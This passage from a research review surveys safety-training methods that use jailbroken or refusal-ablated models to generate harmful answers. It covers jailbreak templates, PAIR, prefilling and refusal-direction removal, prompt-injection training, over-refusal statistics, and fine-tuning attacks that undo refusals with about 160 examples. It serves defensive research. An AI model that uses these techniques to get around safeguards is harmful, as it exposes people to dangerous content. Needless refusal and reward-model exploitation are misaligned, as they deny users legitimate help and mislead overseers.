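The responses in each RAAI pair differ in compliance, as they should, but the inserted phrase also identifies the rejected response. The models may therefore have learned mainly to avoid the phrase, and the fall in harmful rates on plain requests does not rule this out. A model that complies often begins by agreeing to help, in words much like the phrase. Making those words less likely could leave refusal as the most probable opening, which would lower the harmful rate even if the model had learned nothing about the harmful content that follows. This would be another case of the shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues described.

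A developer could check for the shortcut without any further training by comparing the log-likelihood of the tokens in the rejected responses before and after RAAI training, separately for the inserted text and the text the model wrote itself. If only the inserted tokens had become much less likely, the model would have learned to avoid the phrase.

A full ablation would train four copies of the same model on the same prompts.

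| Copy | Treatment of the inserted text |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stays in the rejected response and counts towards the loss, as in the original method |
| 2 | Stays in the rejected response as context but does not count towards the loss |
| 3 | Cut from the rejected response before training |
| 4 | Also placed before the refusal in the chosen response, so that it no longer predicts the label |

In the fourth copy, the phrase would be treated as context in both responses, because otherwise training would teach the model to write it. This copy resembles a safety recovery example, but with an agreeable opening instead of a harmful one. The third copy needs some care, because cutting the phrase can leave a broken sentence, which would be a new marker.

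Each copy should then be tested on plain requests, on requests prefilled with RAAI's own phrase, and on requests prefilled with a differently worded agreeable phrase. If the first copy resisted RAAI's phrase but failed against the other one, while the second and fourth resisted both, the original data would have taught a shortcut. Similar results for all four would mean that the phrase does little harm and developers can leave it in. A fifth copy, trained on the refusals alone, would supply the missing baseline.

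Chae and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2025 and have posted no revision. No independent replication appears to have come out by December 2026, so the training results still come only from their two models.

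## How developers obtain harmful answers for training, 2025 to 2026

Developers of models much larger than the two in the RAAI experiments also need harmful answers. NVIDIA got them by jailbreaking other developers' aligned models and used them to train a reward model. Anthropic got them from a helpful-only model and used them to train a classifier. A group from Microsoft and two Chinese universities got them by switching off refusal inside the model they were studying, and used them only to measure activations.

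### Jailbreaking several open models

In December 2025, NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano, an open-weight model with 31.6 billion parameters. An appendix to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the model's safety preference data, which covers both harmful and harmless requests.

For a harmful request, the chosen response is a safe answer, which NVIDIA obtained by wrapping the request in instructions to respond safely. The rejected response is a harmful answer. NVIDIA obtained some of these using jailbreak templates, and others by sending the plain request and keeping the answer if a safety classifier flagged it as harmful.

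For a harmless request, the chosen response is an ordinary answer that passed the classifier, and the rejected response is a needless refusal, which NVIDIA got by instructing the model to refuse. RAAI's data contains no such pairs. In NVIDIA's data, always preferring the refusal would be wrong for every harmless request.

NVIDIA generated the answers with five open models, which it does not name. After filtering, it randomly selected one chosen and one rejected response for each request. Using five models makes it easier to find a harmful answer. If each model answers a given request harmfully 5% of the time, and their failures are independent, at least one of the five will do so about 23% of the time. Real models probably fail on many of the same requests, so the gain would be smaller.

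The pairs helped train a reward model, which scores other models' answers. NVIDIA started from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It reads a conversation and two candidate responses, reasons about them, and scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. It also ranks the pair from 1, if the first response is far better, to 6, if the second is. Its own training reward is

$$R=-10\,I-|p_1-g_1|-|p_2-g_2|-|p_r-g_r|$$

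where p₁, p₂ and p_r are the predicted scores and ranking, g₁, g₂ and g_r are the correct ones, and I is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose a refusal should get 5, a harmful answer 1, and the pair a ranking of 1. Predictions of 4, 2 and 2 earn −3. Predictions of 2, 4 and 5, which favour the harmful answer, earn −10.

NVIDIA then used the reward model in reinforcement learning. Nemotron wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model compared each response with the next one in a circle. This takes 16 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120. The stored harmful answers therefore influenced Nemotron only through the reward model's scores.

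### Whether mixed authorship matters here

Wang and colleagues' warning about DPO pairs from different models applies only partly to a reward model. All five models could supply both chosen and rejected responses, so the model that wrote a response does not determine its label, but it could still be a clue. Suppose four of the models answer 5% of plain harmful requests and the fifth answers half of them. The fifth model would write about 71% of the harmful candidates but only about 20% of the safe ones, and choosing randomly among the candidates would not correct this.

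In NVIDIA's reinforcement learning, all 16 responses come from Nemotron, so a reward model that relied on authorship would have little basis for telling them apart. Its safety scores would probably be unreliable.

A bigger problem could be that the reward model learns to penalize the templates' role-play instead of the harm. The answers to plain requests should help prevent this, but NVIDIA does not report what share of the data they make up. Reinforcement learning also tends to exploit weaknesses in the reward model, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a later and larger model, notes that more capable models do this more and more.

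The over-refusal pairs also matter because NVIDIA adjusts rewards to favour shorter responses, adding up to 0.47 points for a short answer. Refusals are usually short, so this adjustment could encourage needless ones if they weren't penalised.

NVIDIA did use Nemotron's own answers when it experimented with DPO to reduce calls to unavailable tools, a problem unrelated to refusals. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 2,000 problems. After 50 training steps, the rate of such calls on GPQA fell from 8.33% to 0.7%, and accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.2%. This fits Wang and colleagues' findings, but NVIDIA did not test pairs from other models. NVIDIA did not use DPO for the released model because reinforcement learning worked about as well.

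### Nemotron's safety results and later changes

NVIDIA's main results table for Nemotron 3 Nano covers knowledge, reasoning, agent tasks, chat, long documents and languages, but not safety, including refusals, over-refusal and jailbreaks. NVIDIA also did not report training the reward model without the safety pairs, so the effect of those pairs is unknown.

The catalogue entry for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* names two datasets used for safety evaluation but gives no scores. One of them, Nemotron Content Safety Dataset v2, also supplied training prompts and was used to train the guard model that filtered the data. If that dataset overlooks a kind of harm, the filter and the evaluation could both miss it. The model's listed risks include jailbreaks that degrade its safety training, and NVIDIA recommends adding separate guardrails.

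NVIDIA changed its approach for the 120-billion-parameter model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). It first classified each prompt by the kind of response it needed, such as a brief refusal, a helpline, or an answer to only the harmless part. Another model then wrote some brief reasoning about safety and a matching response. NVIDIA also added reinforcement learning tasks for over-refusal and jailbreaks.

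NVIDIA still used attacks to produce training data for Nemotron 3 Super, but mainly prompts rather than answers. It used a method based on PAIR to rewrite harmful requests until they worked against an early version of the model, then trained on the successful rewrites. This resembles the attack-prompt datasets of 2023, except that NVIDIA used reinforcement learning instead of fixed refusals. The listed training data for the new reward model includes human preferences but no synthetic safety pairs. Instead, NVIDIA gives the reward model written principles, including some on safety. NVIDIA may have stopped using jailbreak-generated answers, although the list may not be complete.

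For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA kept about 45,000 safety examples from Nemotron 3 Super and added translations into six languages, bringing the total to about 135,000. NVIDIA also trained the model to resist malicious instructions hidden in documents that an agent reads. Nemotron 3 Super rewrote each instruction until Nemotron 3 Nano followed it, and NVIDIA kept only the successful attacks. A program can check whether the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, so this training needs neither a judge nor a stored harmful answer.

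Outside tests suggest that Ultra still needs more protection when it acts as an agent. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), direct attacks on the undefended model succeeded 70.5% of the time and indirect attacks 48.6%, averaged over three kinds of task. These figures concern actions taken with tools, so they are weak evidence about refusals in chat.

### Using a helpful-only model

Developers can obtain harmful answers without a jailbreak by using a helpful-only model, which they have not trained to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used such a model to build filters for its Claude models. The filters target information that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

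1. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. Explaining school chemistry is permitted, for example, while help with acquiring restricted chemicals is not.
2. The helpful-only model wrote requests covering the list, followed by harmful and harmless outputs for each request.
3. Another language model removed accidental refusals, which even a helpful-only model sometimes writes.
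4. Anthropic made the examples more varied through translation, paraphrasing and known jailbreaks. The helpful-only model also wrote new attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
5. Anthropic trained one classifier to check what users send and another to check what the model writes.

The third step keeps refusals from being labelled as "harmful outputs", which would teach the classifier to block them. Authorship is less of a problem because the same model wrote both the harmful and the harmless outputs. Jailbreaks still appear in the data, but as disguises that the classifiers must recognise.

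The output classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. For an output of T tokens, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}+\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{label}}(y,p_k)$$

where y is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, and p_k is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. The label loss is −log p_k if the output is harmful and −log(1 − p_k) if it is harmless. For a harmful output, an estimate of 0.9 therefore costs about 0.11 and an estimate of 0.2 costs about 1.61. The text loss trains the classifier to predict the words themselves, which helps keep training stable. In a chatbot, that term would teach the model to write harmful answers, but here the classifier only returns a score.

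If the score passes a threshold, the software stops the answer. This gives some of the protection partway through an answer that Qi and colleagues wanted from safety recovery training, without changing the chatbot's refusals. The data could also have served as rejected responses in preference training, but Anthropic used it to train the separate classifiers.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten test questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, the prototype refused many more harmless requests than later versions did.

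In automated tests, a later version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out from training, compared with 14% without classifiers. It increased refusals in real Claude traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Neither version had both extensive human testing and a low refusal rate. Both also cover a narrow range of harm, and a filter for every topic that chatbots refuse might have more trouble with borderline requests.

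### Switching off refusal inside the model

Chua and colleagues needed harmful answers for HARC ("harmfulness and refusal coupling"), a training method they published in July 2026. The released aligned models they worked with refused harmful requests, so they removed the refusal direction while the model was writing, as Arditi and colleagues had done, and collected the resulting answers.

HARC is based on their finding that jailbreaks can weaken a model's refusal signal, its harmfulness signal or both. The method trains the model to activate both signals whenever a request is harmful. To find the signals in the model's answers, they averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers, refusals and ordinary harmless answers, then subtracted one average from another:

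$$v_{\mathrm{harm}}\propto \bar h_{\mathrm{harmful}}-\bar h_{\mathrm{harmless}},\qquad v_{\mathrm{refuse}}\propto \bar h_{\mathrm{refusal}}-\bar h_{\mathrm{harmful}}$$

They also used the harmfulness and refusal directions from the prompt. During training, the loss for a harmful request is

$$\mathcal{L}_h=\max(0,\,m-p_{\mathrm{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\mathrm{refuse}})$$

Here p measures how closely the activations align with each direction, and m is a target of 0.5. Suppose a request has a harmfulness value of 0.6 but a refusal value of 0.1, as might happen with a DAN prompt. The first term is zero and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens only the refusal signal. For harmless requests, the loss penalises any positive value. The two terms are independent, so the "coupling" comes from raising both signals on the same requests.

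Training includes a similar loss on the answers, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals, and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on harmless requests. It never uses the harmful answers as text to imitate or as rejected responses.

The table compares HARC with SFT and with DPO on 3,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The harm score runs from 0 to 100 and is an average over four attacks, including PAIR and CodeAttack. Over-refusal is the percentage of safe XSTest questions refused, and general ability is an average over five tests.

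| Model and training | Harm score | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | 15.7 | 23.9 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 6.7 | 48.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HARC then DPO | 1.5 | 10.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 63.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 25.7 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
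| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 32.4 | 16.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HARC then DPO | 26.0 | 5.7 | 71.1 |

The harm score, which Chua and colleagues call an attack success rate, is the average of a judge's marks from 1 to 5, rescaled so that an answer marked 3 counts as half a success.

HARC balances avoiding harmful answers with answering safe questions much better than SFT or DPO alone. DPO gave Llama a slightly lower harm score than HARC did, but made it refuse almost half of the safe questions. Adding DPO after HARC helped Llama but nearly doubled Qwen's harm score, so the combination is not reliably better.

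The penalty on changing harmless answers accounts for much of the low over-refusal rate. Adding only that penalty to SFT reduced Llama's over-refusal from 23.9% to 6.5%, although the average harm score on three attacks rose from 18.0 to 23.3. Developers could use a similar penalty with RAAI pairs.

The harmful answers contributed less than HARC's design suggests. Chua and colleagues trained a version of HARC that applied the loss to the prompt but not the answer. Its harm score on the same three attacks was 12.0 for Llama, the same as full HARC, and 14.7 for Qwen, slightly better than full HARC's 17.3. The loss on the answer did reduce over-refusal, from 3.9% to 3.5% for Llama and from 5.7% to 2.6% for Qwen. Each result comes from a single training run, and the harmful answers also help determine which layers HARC trains, so the comparison may not remove all of their influence.

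HARC also lowered the harm scores of larger models, from 61.8 to 6.4 for Llama-3.1-70B and from 52.3 to 14.8 for Qwen2.5-72B. Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal as close to the original level, but Qwen2.5-72B's rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8% on CoCoNot, another test of needless refusal. CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to stop, and HARC lowered Llama-3.1-8B's harm score on it only from 35.0 to 29.0. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed to defeat HARC.

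### Who needs jailbreak-generated answers

A developer that trains its own models can make a helpful-only version by leaving refusals out of the instruction training. That version answers harmful requests directly, without the role-play of a jailbreak template or the phrase that RAAI inserts. Its answers should also be close in style to those of the model the developer wants to train, which suits preference training. The developer still needs jailbreaks for testing, but probably not for producing rejected responses.

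NVIDIA also trains its own models but chose to jailbreak other developers' models. One possible reason is that a reward model benefits from varied answers, whereas DPO seems to work best with answers from the model being trained.

Universities and companies that adapt released aligned models have more use for jailbreaks because they usually have no helpful-only version. They can also remove the refusal direction, but Chua and colleagues did not test the resulting answers as rejected responses, so it is unknown whether they would make better pairs than RAAI's. Templates are most practical when a team can only send prompts to a model, for instance to collect answers from several sources for a reward model.

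### Hazards of keeping and publishing harmful answers

Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert gains most from a model if its answers are accurate, detailed and available for nearly every step of a dangerous process, so they focus on jailbreaks that work across a whole subject. A dataset that a helpful-only model wrote to cover that subject could be just as useful to an attacker, who wouldn't need a jailbreak. Public datasets already contain harmful answers from older, weaker models, but a current model's answers would be more dangerous because they would be more likely to work.

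Attackers can also use the data for training. Qi and colleagues removed most of Llama 2's refusals with 100 harmful examples. Chua and colleagues tried a similar attack on HARC using the harmful answers generated while building it. About 160 examples were enough to return Llama-3.1-8B to its original behaviour under attack. Preference pairs carry the same risk, since swapping the chosen and rejected labels turns refusal data into training for compliance. A developer could do similar damage by accidentally including rejected responses in an SFT dataset.

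NVIDIA reports that it limits access to dataset generation and model development to people who need it, and restricts access to datasets during training. It also used a guard model to exclude harmful material from Nemotron's training data. The harmful answers it collected on purpose trained the reward model, not Nemotron itself. NVIDIA released the reward model and most of Nemotron's training data, so anyone planning a similar release would need to check the preference data separately. The catalogue entry gives no retention period for harmful answers.

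Anthropic withheld some details of its method to protect the system. Chua and colleagues released their code but printed only the first few words of a sample harmful answer. As a further precaution, developers using their method could discard everything after the first 32 tokens of each answer, because the method measures only those tokens. They would have to keep the 32 tokens until training ended, since the software recalculates the directions every 200 steps.

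Preference training needs longer harmful answers, but RAAI takes little compute, so a developer could delete the answers after training and generate new ones if needed. The developer could keep the requests, settings and judge's labels as a record of how the data was made, but would need to protect the settings because they describe a working attack.

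## Changing attackers and training without harmful answers, 2025 to 2026

When a developer trains on RAAI pairs, the data is set before training starts, so the model may learn to resist the attack that produced the data but still fail against others. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests in which defences that withstood fixed attacks often failed once the attacker adapted to them.

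Some researchers keep changing the attacks during training. Others leave harmful answers out of the training data or train for a goal other than refusal.

### One model as attacker and defender

Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, trains a model against its own attacks. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up this training as a game in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*.

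1. The software draws a plain prompt from WildJailbreak. Half of the 26,000 prompts are harmful and half are harmless.
2. As attacker, the model rewrites the prompt. A harmful prompt should keep its intent but look innocent, and a harmless one should look suspicious. Half of the prompts skip this step, so the model also practises on plain requests.
3. As defender, the model answers the prompt without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
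4. A judge called WildGuard labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the model in both roles.

The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses them for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's. If each part is worth one point, the defender scores 2 for refusing a harmful prompt, −2 for complying with it, and 0 for refusing a harmless prompt. The attacker can therefore gain by provoking a needless refusal, so refusing everything is a poor strategy for the defender.

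Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the defender gave a harmful answer to even one prompt, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to the lowest score, −1. The defender could then improve its score to at least 0 by refusing everything, so the game would not be at equilibrium. The proof doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and it counts an answer as safe if the judge rates it safe.

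This training still uses harmful answers. A low reward makes an answer less likely, much as DPO makes a rejected response less likely. But the model writes these answers during training, in reply to its latest attacks, so nobody has to collect or store them.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, before and after training for three attack methods not used in that training. Judges other than WildGuard scored the answers.

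| Model | X-Teaming | PAIR | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 88.0 → 62.0 | 29.7 → 14.8 | 51.8 → 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.0 → 80.0 | 30.5 → 18.5 | 55.5 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 76.0 → 66.0 | 21.8 → 10.8 | 17.0 → 10.5 |

The training carried over to new attacks, but X-Teaming still usually succeeded. It spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, while the game has only one turn.

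Over-refusal changed little. The three Qwen models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered slightly more of the safe XSTest questions than before. The share they answered of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks fell by 1 to 5 percentage points. For comparison, Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while it learns to refuse. It almost eliminated harmful answers from the Llama model, but the share of safe XSTest questions the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

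To protect general ability, they mixed in 30,000 ordinary examples that the model had answered itself. AlpacaEval scores then held steady or rose for the Qwen models and fell from 24.7% to 21.4% for Llama. Without these examples, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score dropped from 36.9% to 21.0%. A version that played the same game without hidden reasoning scored 37.7%, so the new reasoning format probably caused that drop.

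The changing attacker's contribution is less clear. A copy of the 14-billion-parameter model trained only as defender, with the same ordinary examples, complied with 50.5% of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts, compared with 37.2% for the full method. The two performed equally on DAN prompts. But the defender-only copy seems to have trained only on undisguised prompts, since the attacker supplies the disguises. A copy trained on WildJailbreak's ready-made disguised requests would have better isolated the effect of a changing attacker.

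### Retraining the target

Lee and colleagues designed their GFlowNet attacker to write varied prompts. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, September 2025) found that the attacker still concentrated on a few easy topics, such as finding out where somebody lives. Its method stops rewarding the attacker for a topic once the attacker has exploited it.

1. The attacker trains against the target model, and the software saves every prompt that draws a harmful answer.
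2. The target writes a refusal to each saved prompt, following an instruction to refuse, and trains on the results.
3. The attacker goes back to its original parameters and starts again. Its old prompts now earn little reward, so it has to find others.
4. After about five rounds, the developer pools the prompts from all of them and uses a sample to train the final model.

Pooling matters because training a target in stages might give the latest round too much influence. The extra retraining added 78 minutes to a run of about 22.5 hours.

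Yun and colleagues compared six ways of generating prompts by training four target models on 1,024 prompts from each. They then attacked every trained model with prompts from the different methods. On average, models trained on Active Attacks prompts resisted 99.7% of attacks, compared with 91.0% for models trained on GFlowNet prompts and 39.6% for models without this training. The averages for trained models include attacks from the method that generated their training prompts.

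In a more informative head-to-head test, Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on Active Attacks prompts. The paper describes this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio compares different attackers on different targets, and it is large mainly because 0.07% is close to zero.

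Yun and colleagues collected the prompts by attacking a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, then used them to train nine larger models with up to 70 billion parameters. All nine resisted at least 97% of attacks. When trained on GFlowNet prompts instead, the models resisted between 56% and almost 100%.

These results have the same two gaps as Lee and colleagues' earlier ones. The published examples are short, direct questions, so the tests provide little evidence about disguised requests, and none of the tests measured over-refusal. Yun and colleagues ran six general tests on the smallest model, and no score fell by more than 0.6 points.

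### Inventing disguises in advance

IMAGINE, a method from August 2025, is designed to generate jailbreak-like requests before attackers use them. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of safety data and real jailbreaks. The two kinds of text occupied different regions, and IMAGINE's generated requests are meant to fill the gap.

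They first trained a Qwen model on 600 pairs of plain and disguised harmful requests, so that it could write disguises. They then trained six further versions in turn, each with a loss that pushes its requests away from those of earlier versions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}=\operatorname{avg}\lVert z_{\mathrm{new}}-z'_{\mathrm{new}}\rVert^2-\operatorname{avg}\lVert z_{\mathrm{new}}-z_{\mathrm{old}}\rVert^2$$

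Here z is a request's embedding. The loss is low when a version's requests are close to each other and far from older requests. Since meaningless text could also have a low loss, other terms pull the requests towards harmful examples and away from harmless ones.

Liu, Sheng and colleagues trained models with DPO on 3,000 examples from IMAGINE, on 3,000 from an existing dataset, or on both. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. TAP searches through many rewritten versions of a request, and ReNeLLM hides a request inside ready-made scenarios.

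| Model and attack | Original | IMAGINE | PKU-SafeRLHF | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPTFuzzer | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TAP | 48 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ReNeLLM | 100 | 92 | 100 | 84 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GPTFuzzer | 76 | 4 | 28 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 36 | 0 | 14 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM | 100 | 78 | 26 | 10 |

IMAGINE works best as an addition to other data. IMAGINE and PKU-SafeRLHF each left GPTFuzzer's success rate on Qwen at 90%, but combining them strangely brought it to zero. The larger dataset doesn't explain the drop, because adding 3,000 simply reworded requests to PKU-SafeRLHF left the rate at 92%. Against ReNeLLM, PKU-SafeRLHF protected Llama much better than IMAGINE did. All the rates are multiples of 2%, so each was probably measured on about 50 requests.

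The paper does not describe how the chosen and rejected responses were written. The untrained models gave harmful answers to only 8% to 20% of IMAGINE's own requests, so most of these requests would not have produced a rejected response without a further attack.

Adding IMAGINE to PKU-SafeRLHF data changed Qwen's MMLU score only slightly, from 65.5% to 65.8%. Adding it to HH-RLHF data lowered the score from 68.2% to 63.5%. A third model, with a billion parameters, scored about 26% throughout, which is close to chance on four-option questions, so its scores can't be used to detect damage. Liu, Sheng and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

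### Treating a jailbroken prompt like the plain one

Consistency training uses a model's own refusals of plain requests to protect it against jailbreaks. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took the model's response to a clean prompt and trained the model to give it to a "wrapped" version containing a jailbreak:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{clean}}\mid x_{\mathrm{wrapped}})$$

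For example, if the model declines a plain question about cutting down a stop sign, it learns to give the same refusal when the question comes inside a role-play. This is supervised fine-tuning, and the loss doesn't include any harmful answers.

Irpan and colleagues still had to generate harmful answers to choose their examples. They wrapped HarmBench requests in several kinds of jailbreak and kept only the cases where the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model, depending on how readily the model refused.

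They also tried training the model's activations instead of its words. This version trains the activations on the wrapped prompt to match those on the clean prompt, over the text that both prompts share at the end. The loss doesn't include an answer.

The table compares several methods on two models, with figures in percent. The attacks included both jailbreaks from the training data and new ones. The last two columns give the share of harmless prompts that the model answered.

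| Model and training | Attack success, ClearHarm | Attack success, WildGuardTest | Answered, XSTest | Answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, original | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Consistency, words | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Consistency, activations | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Refusals from an older model | 6.1 | 17.4 | 83.3 | 69.9 |
| DPO | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |
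| Gemini 2.5 Flash, original | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Consistency, words | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Consistency, activations | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Refusals from an older model | 11.2 | 13.9 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| DPO | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |

Training on words made Gemini much safer, but it then refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues left harmless examples out of the training data to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect that adding some would reduce these refusals. Jiang and colleagues' experiments with WildJailbreak support this.

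The rows for an older model show results for what the paper calls stale data, meaning refusals written by a previous model. Developers often reuse these refusals, which may be of lower quality or follow outdated guidelines. Stale refusals caused more over-refusal than fresh ones on Gemma and less on Gemini. On both models, and on the smaller Gemma 3 4B, the safer version also answered fewer of the WildJailbreak prompts, so the age of the data may matter less here than how strongly each run pushed the model towards refusing.

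Models trained on stale refusals scored 0.5 to 1.6 points lower on MMLU than those trained on fresh ones. Training on fresh data may have lowered scores too. Gemini scored 85.4% after consistency training on jailbreaks, while the untrained model scored 90.3% in the paper's experiment on sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistakes). If the two tests used the same settings, the jailbreak training lowered the score by about five points.

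### A direct test of rejected responses

The DPO rows are the closest to a direct comparison with rejected-response training. For each wrapped prompt, the chosen response was the model's refusal of the clean prompt, and the rejected response was the harmful answer the jailbreak had produced. Consistency training used the same refusals without the harmful answers. Chae and colleagues' RAAI experiments had no such control.

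Across five models, training with harmful answers did not consistently improve safety. DPO's attack success rate on ClearHarm was clearly lower for two Gemma 3 models and nearly the same for two others. For Gemma 2 27B it was about half as high, but both methods' rates were already low. DPO also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts on all five models. The gap was 13 points on Gemma 3 27B, 9 on Gemini, and 1 to 4 on the other three. This set has only 105 prompts, so the individual differences are uncertain. XSTest showed no clear pattern.

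Irpan and colleagues also tried a method that only makes harmful answers less likely, without a chosen response to learn from. They could not get it to work well, even after much tuning. Harmful answers seem to help only when the model also learns what to write instead.

This comparison does not show how useful RAAI's data is, because its rejected responses came from prompt-based jailbreaks and the model trained on the jailbroken prompts, while RAAI's pairs use plain requests. Consistency training would help little with plain requests, because a model that answers a plain harmful request has no refusal to copy. Mistral-7B-Instruct often complies with such requests, so it would need some other training first.

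### Learning from current answers

In May 2026, Han and colleagues published a version of consistency training that uses the model's current answers instead of stored ones. Two copies start out identical. The student sees the jailbroken prompt and writes an answer, and the teacher, which stays frozen, sees the plain request and scores each token of that answer:

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_{\mathrm{student}}(y_t\mid x_{\mathrm{wrapped}},y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t\mid x_{\mathrm{clean}},y_{<t})$$

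Training lowers δ. If the student opens with an agreeable word to which it gave a probability of 0.6, and the teacher gives that word 0.001, δ is about 6.4 and training pushes the student strongly away from the word. If the student gives a refusal word a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.9, δ is about −1.1 and training makes the word more likely.

As in Self-RedTeam, training penalizes the student's harmful answers, but nobody needs to store them. The method may be weaker on later tokens, because the teacher's input includes what the student has already written. If Qi and colleagues are right about shallow alignment, a teacher given a harmful opening will predict a harmful continuation, and δ will be small from then on. Prefilling would be a good test of whether the method improves only the first few words of an answer.

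Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 HarmBench prompts with PAIR jailbreaks and tested them on 100 others. During training, a model could write up to 14,400 answers to its 100 prompts. Both versions of consistency training reduced the success rate of fixed jailbreaks from 32–38% to at most 4%.

They then trained an attacker model against each defended model, rewarding it for eliciting harmful answers. Against models without defence training, the attacker succeeded on 97% of requests. On Qwen3-4B, it succeeded on about 12% after ordinary consistency training and 0% after the on-policy version. On Qwen3-8B, the rates were 4% and 1%, and on gpt-oss-20b the two methods performed about equally. The paper's abstract gives the ordinary version an average defence rate of 87%, which doesn't match the average attack success of 5% in its results. An attacker that learns from rewards learns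 slowly when it almost never receives one, so a rate near zero may partly reflect a weak attacker.

The capability results favour the on-policy version even more. On GPQA, MATH-500 and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, it matched or beat ordinary consistency training, within the margin of error. The largest gap was on gpt-oss-20b. After ordinary training, the model's accuracy fell to single digits on all three tests, and it refused many more harmless requests.

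Consistency training does not usually cause such a collapse, and the settings may explain some of it. The ordinary version used a learning rate ten times as high and went through the gpt-oss data nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues went through theirs once. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, Han and colleagues also found that gpt-oss collapsed when some training examples contained no reasoning. Short refusals could have had a similar effect, as they did in the DirectRefusal experiments on the safety tax.

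The on-policy version gave better results but needed more computation. Training the three models took about 16 hours with it and about 20 minutes with the ordinary version. Han and colleagues made no comparison with DPO.

### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

All these methods treat refusal as the right response to a harmful request. OpenAI moved away from that approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training depends too much on how a request is phrased. OpenAI's earlier model o3 refused to help ignite a pyrotechnic material when the request sounded malicious, but gave full details when the same question was worded as an engineering problem.

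Safe-completion training judges the answer. The model learns to answer fully, to give general information without dangerous detail, or to decline and suggest an alternative. In reinforcement learning, the reward is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed harmful answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, which earns nothing. A bare refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a safe overview with h = 0.6 earns 0.6. In Self-RedTeam's scoring, the same overview would lose the points for refusal if the judge considered the prompt harmful.

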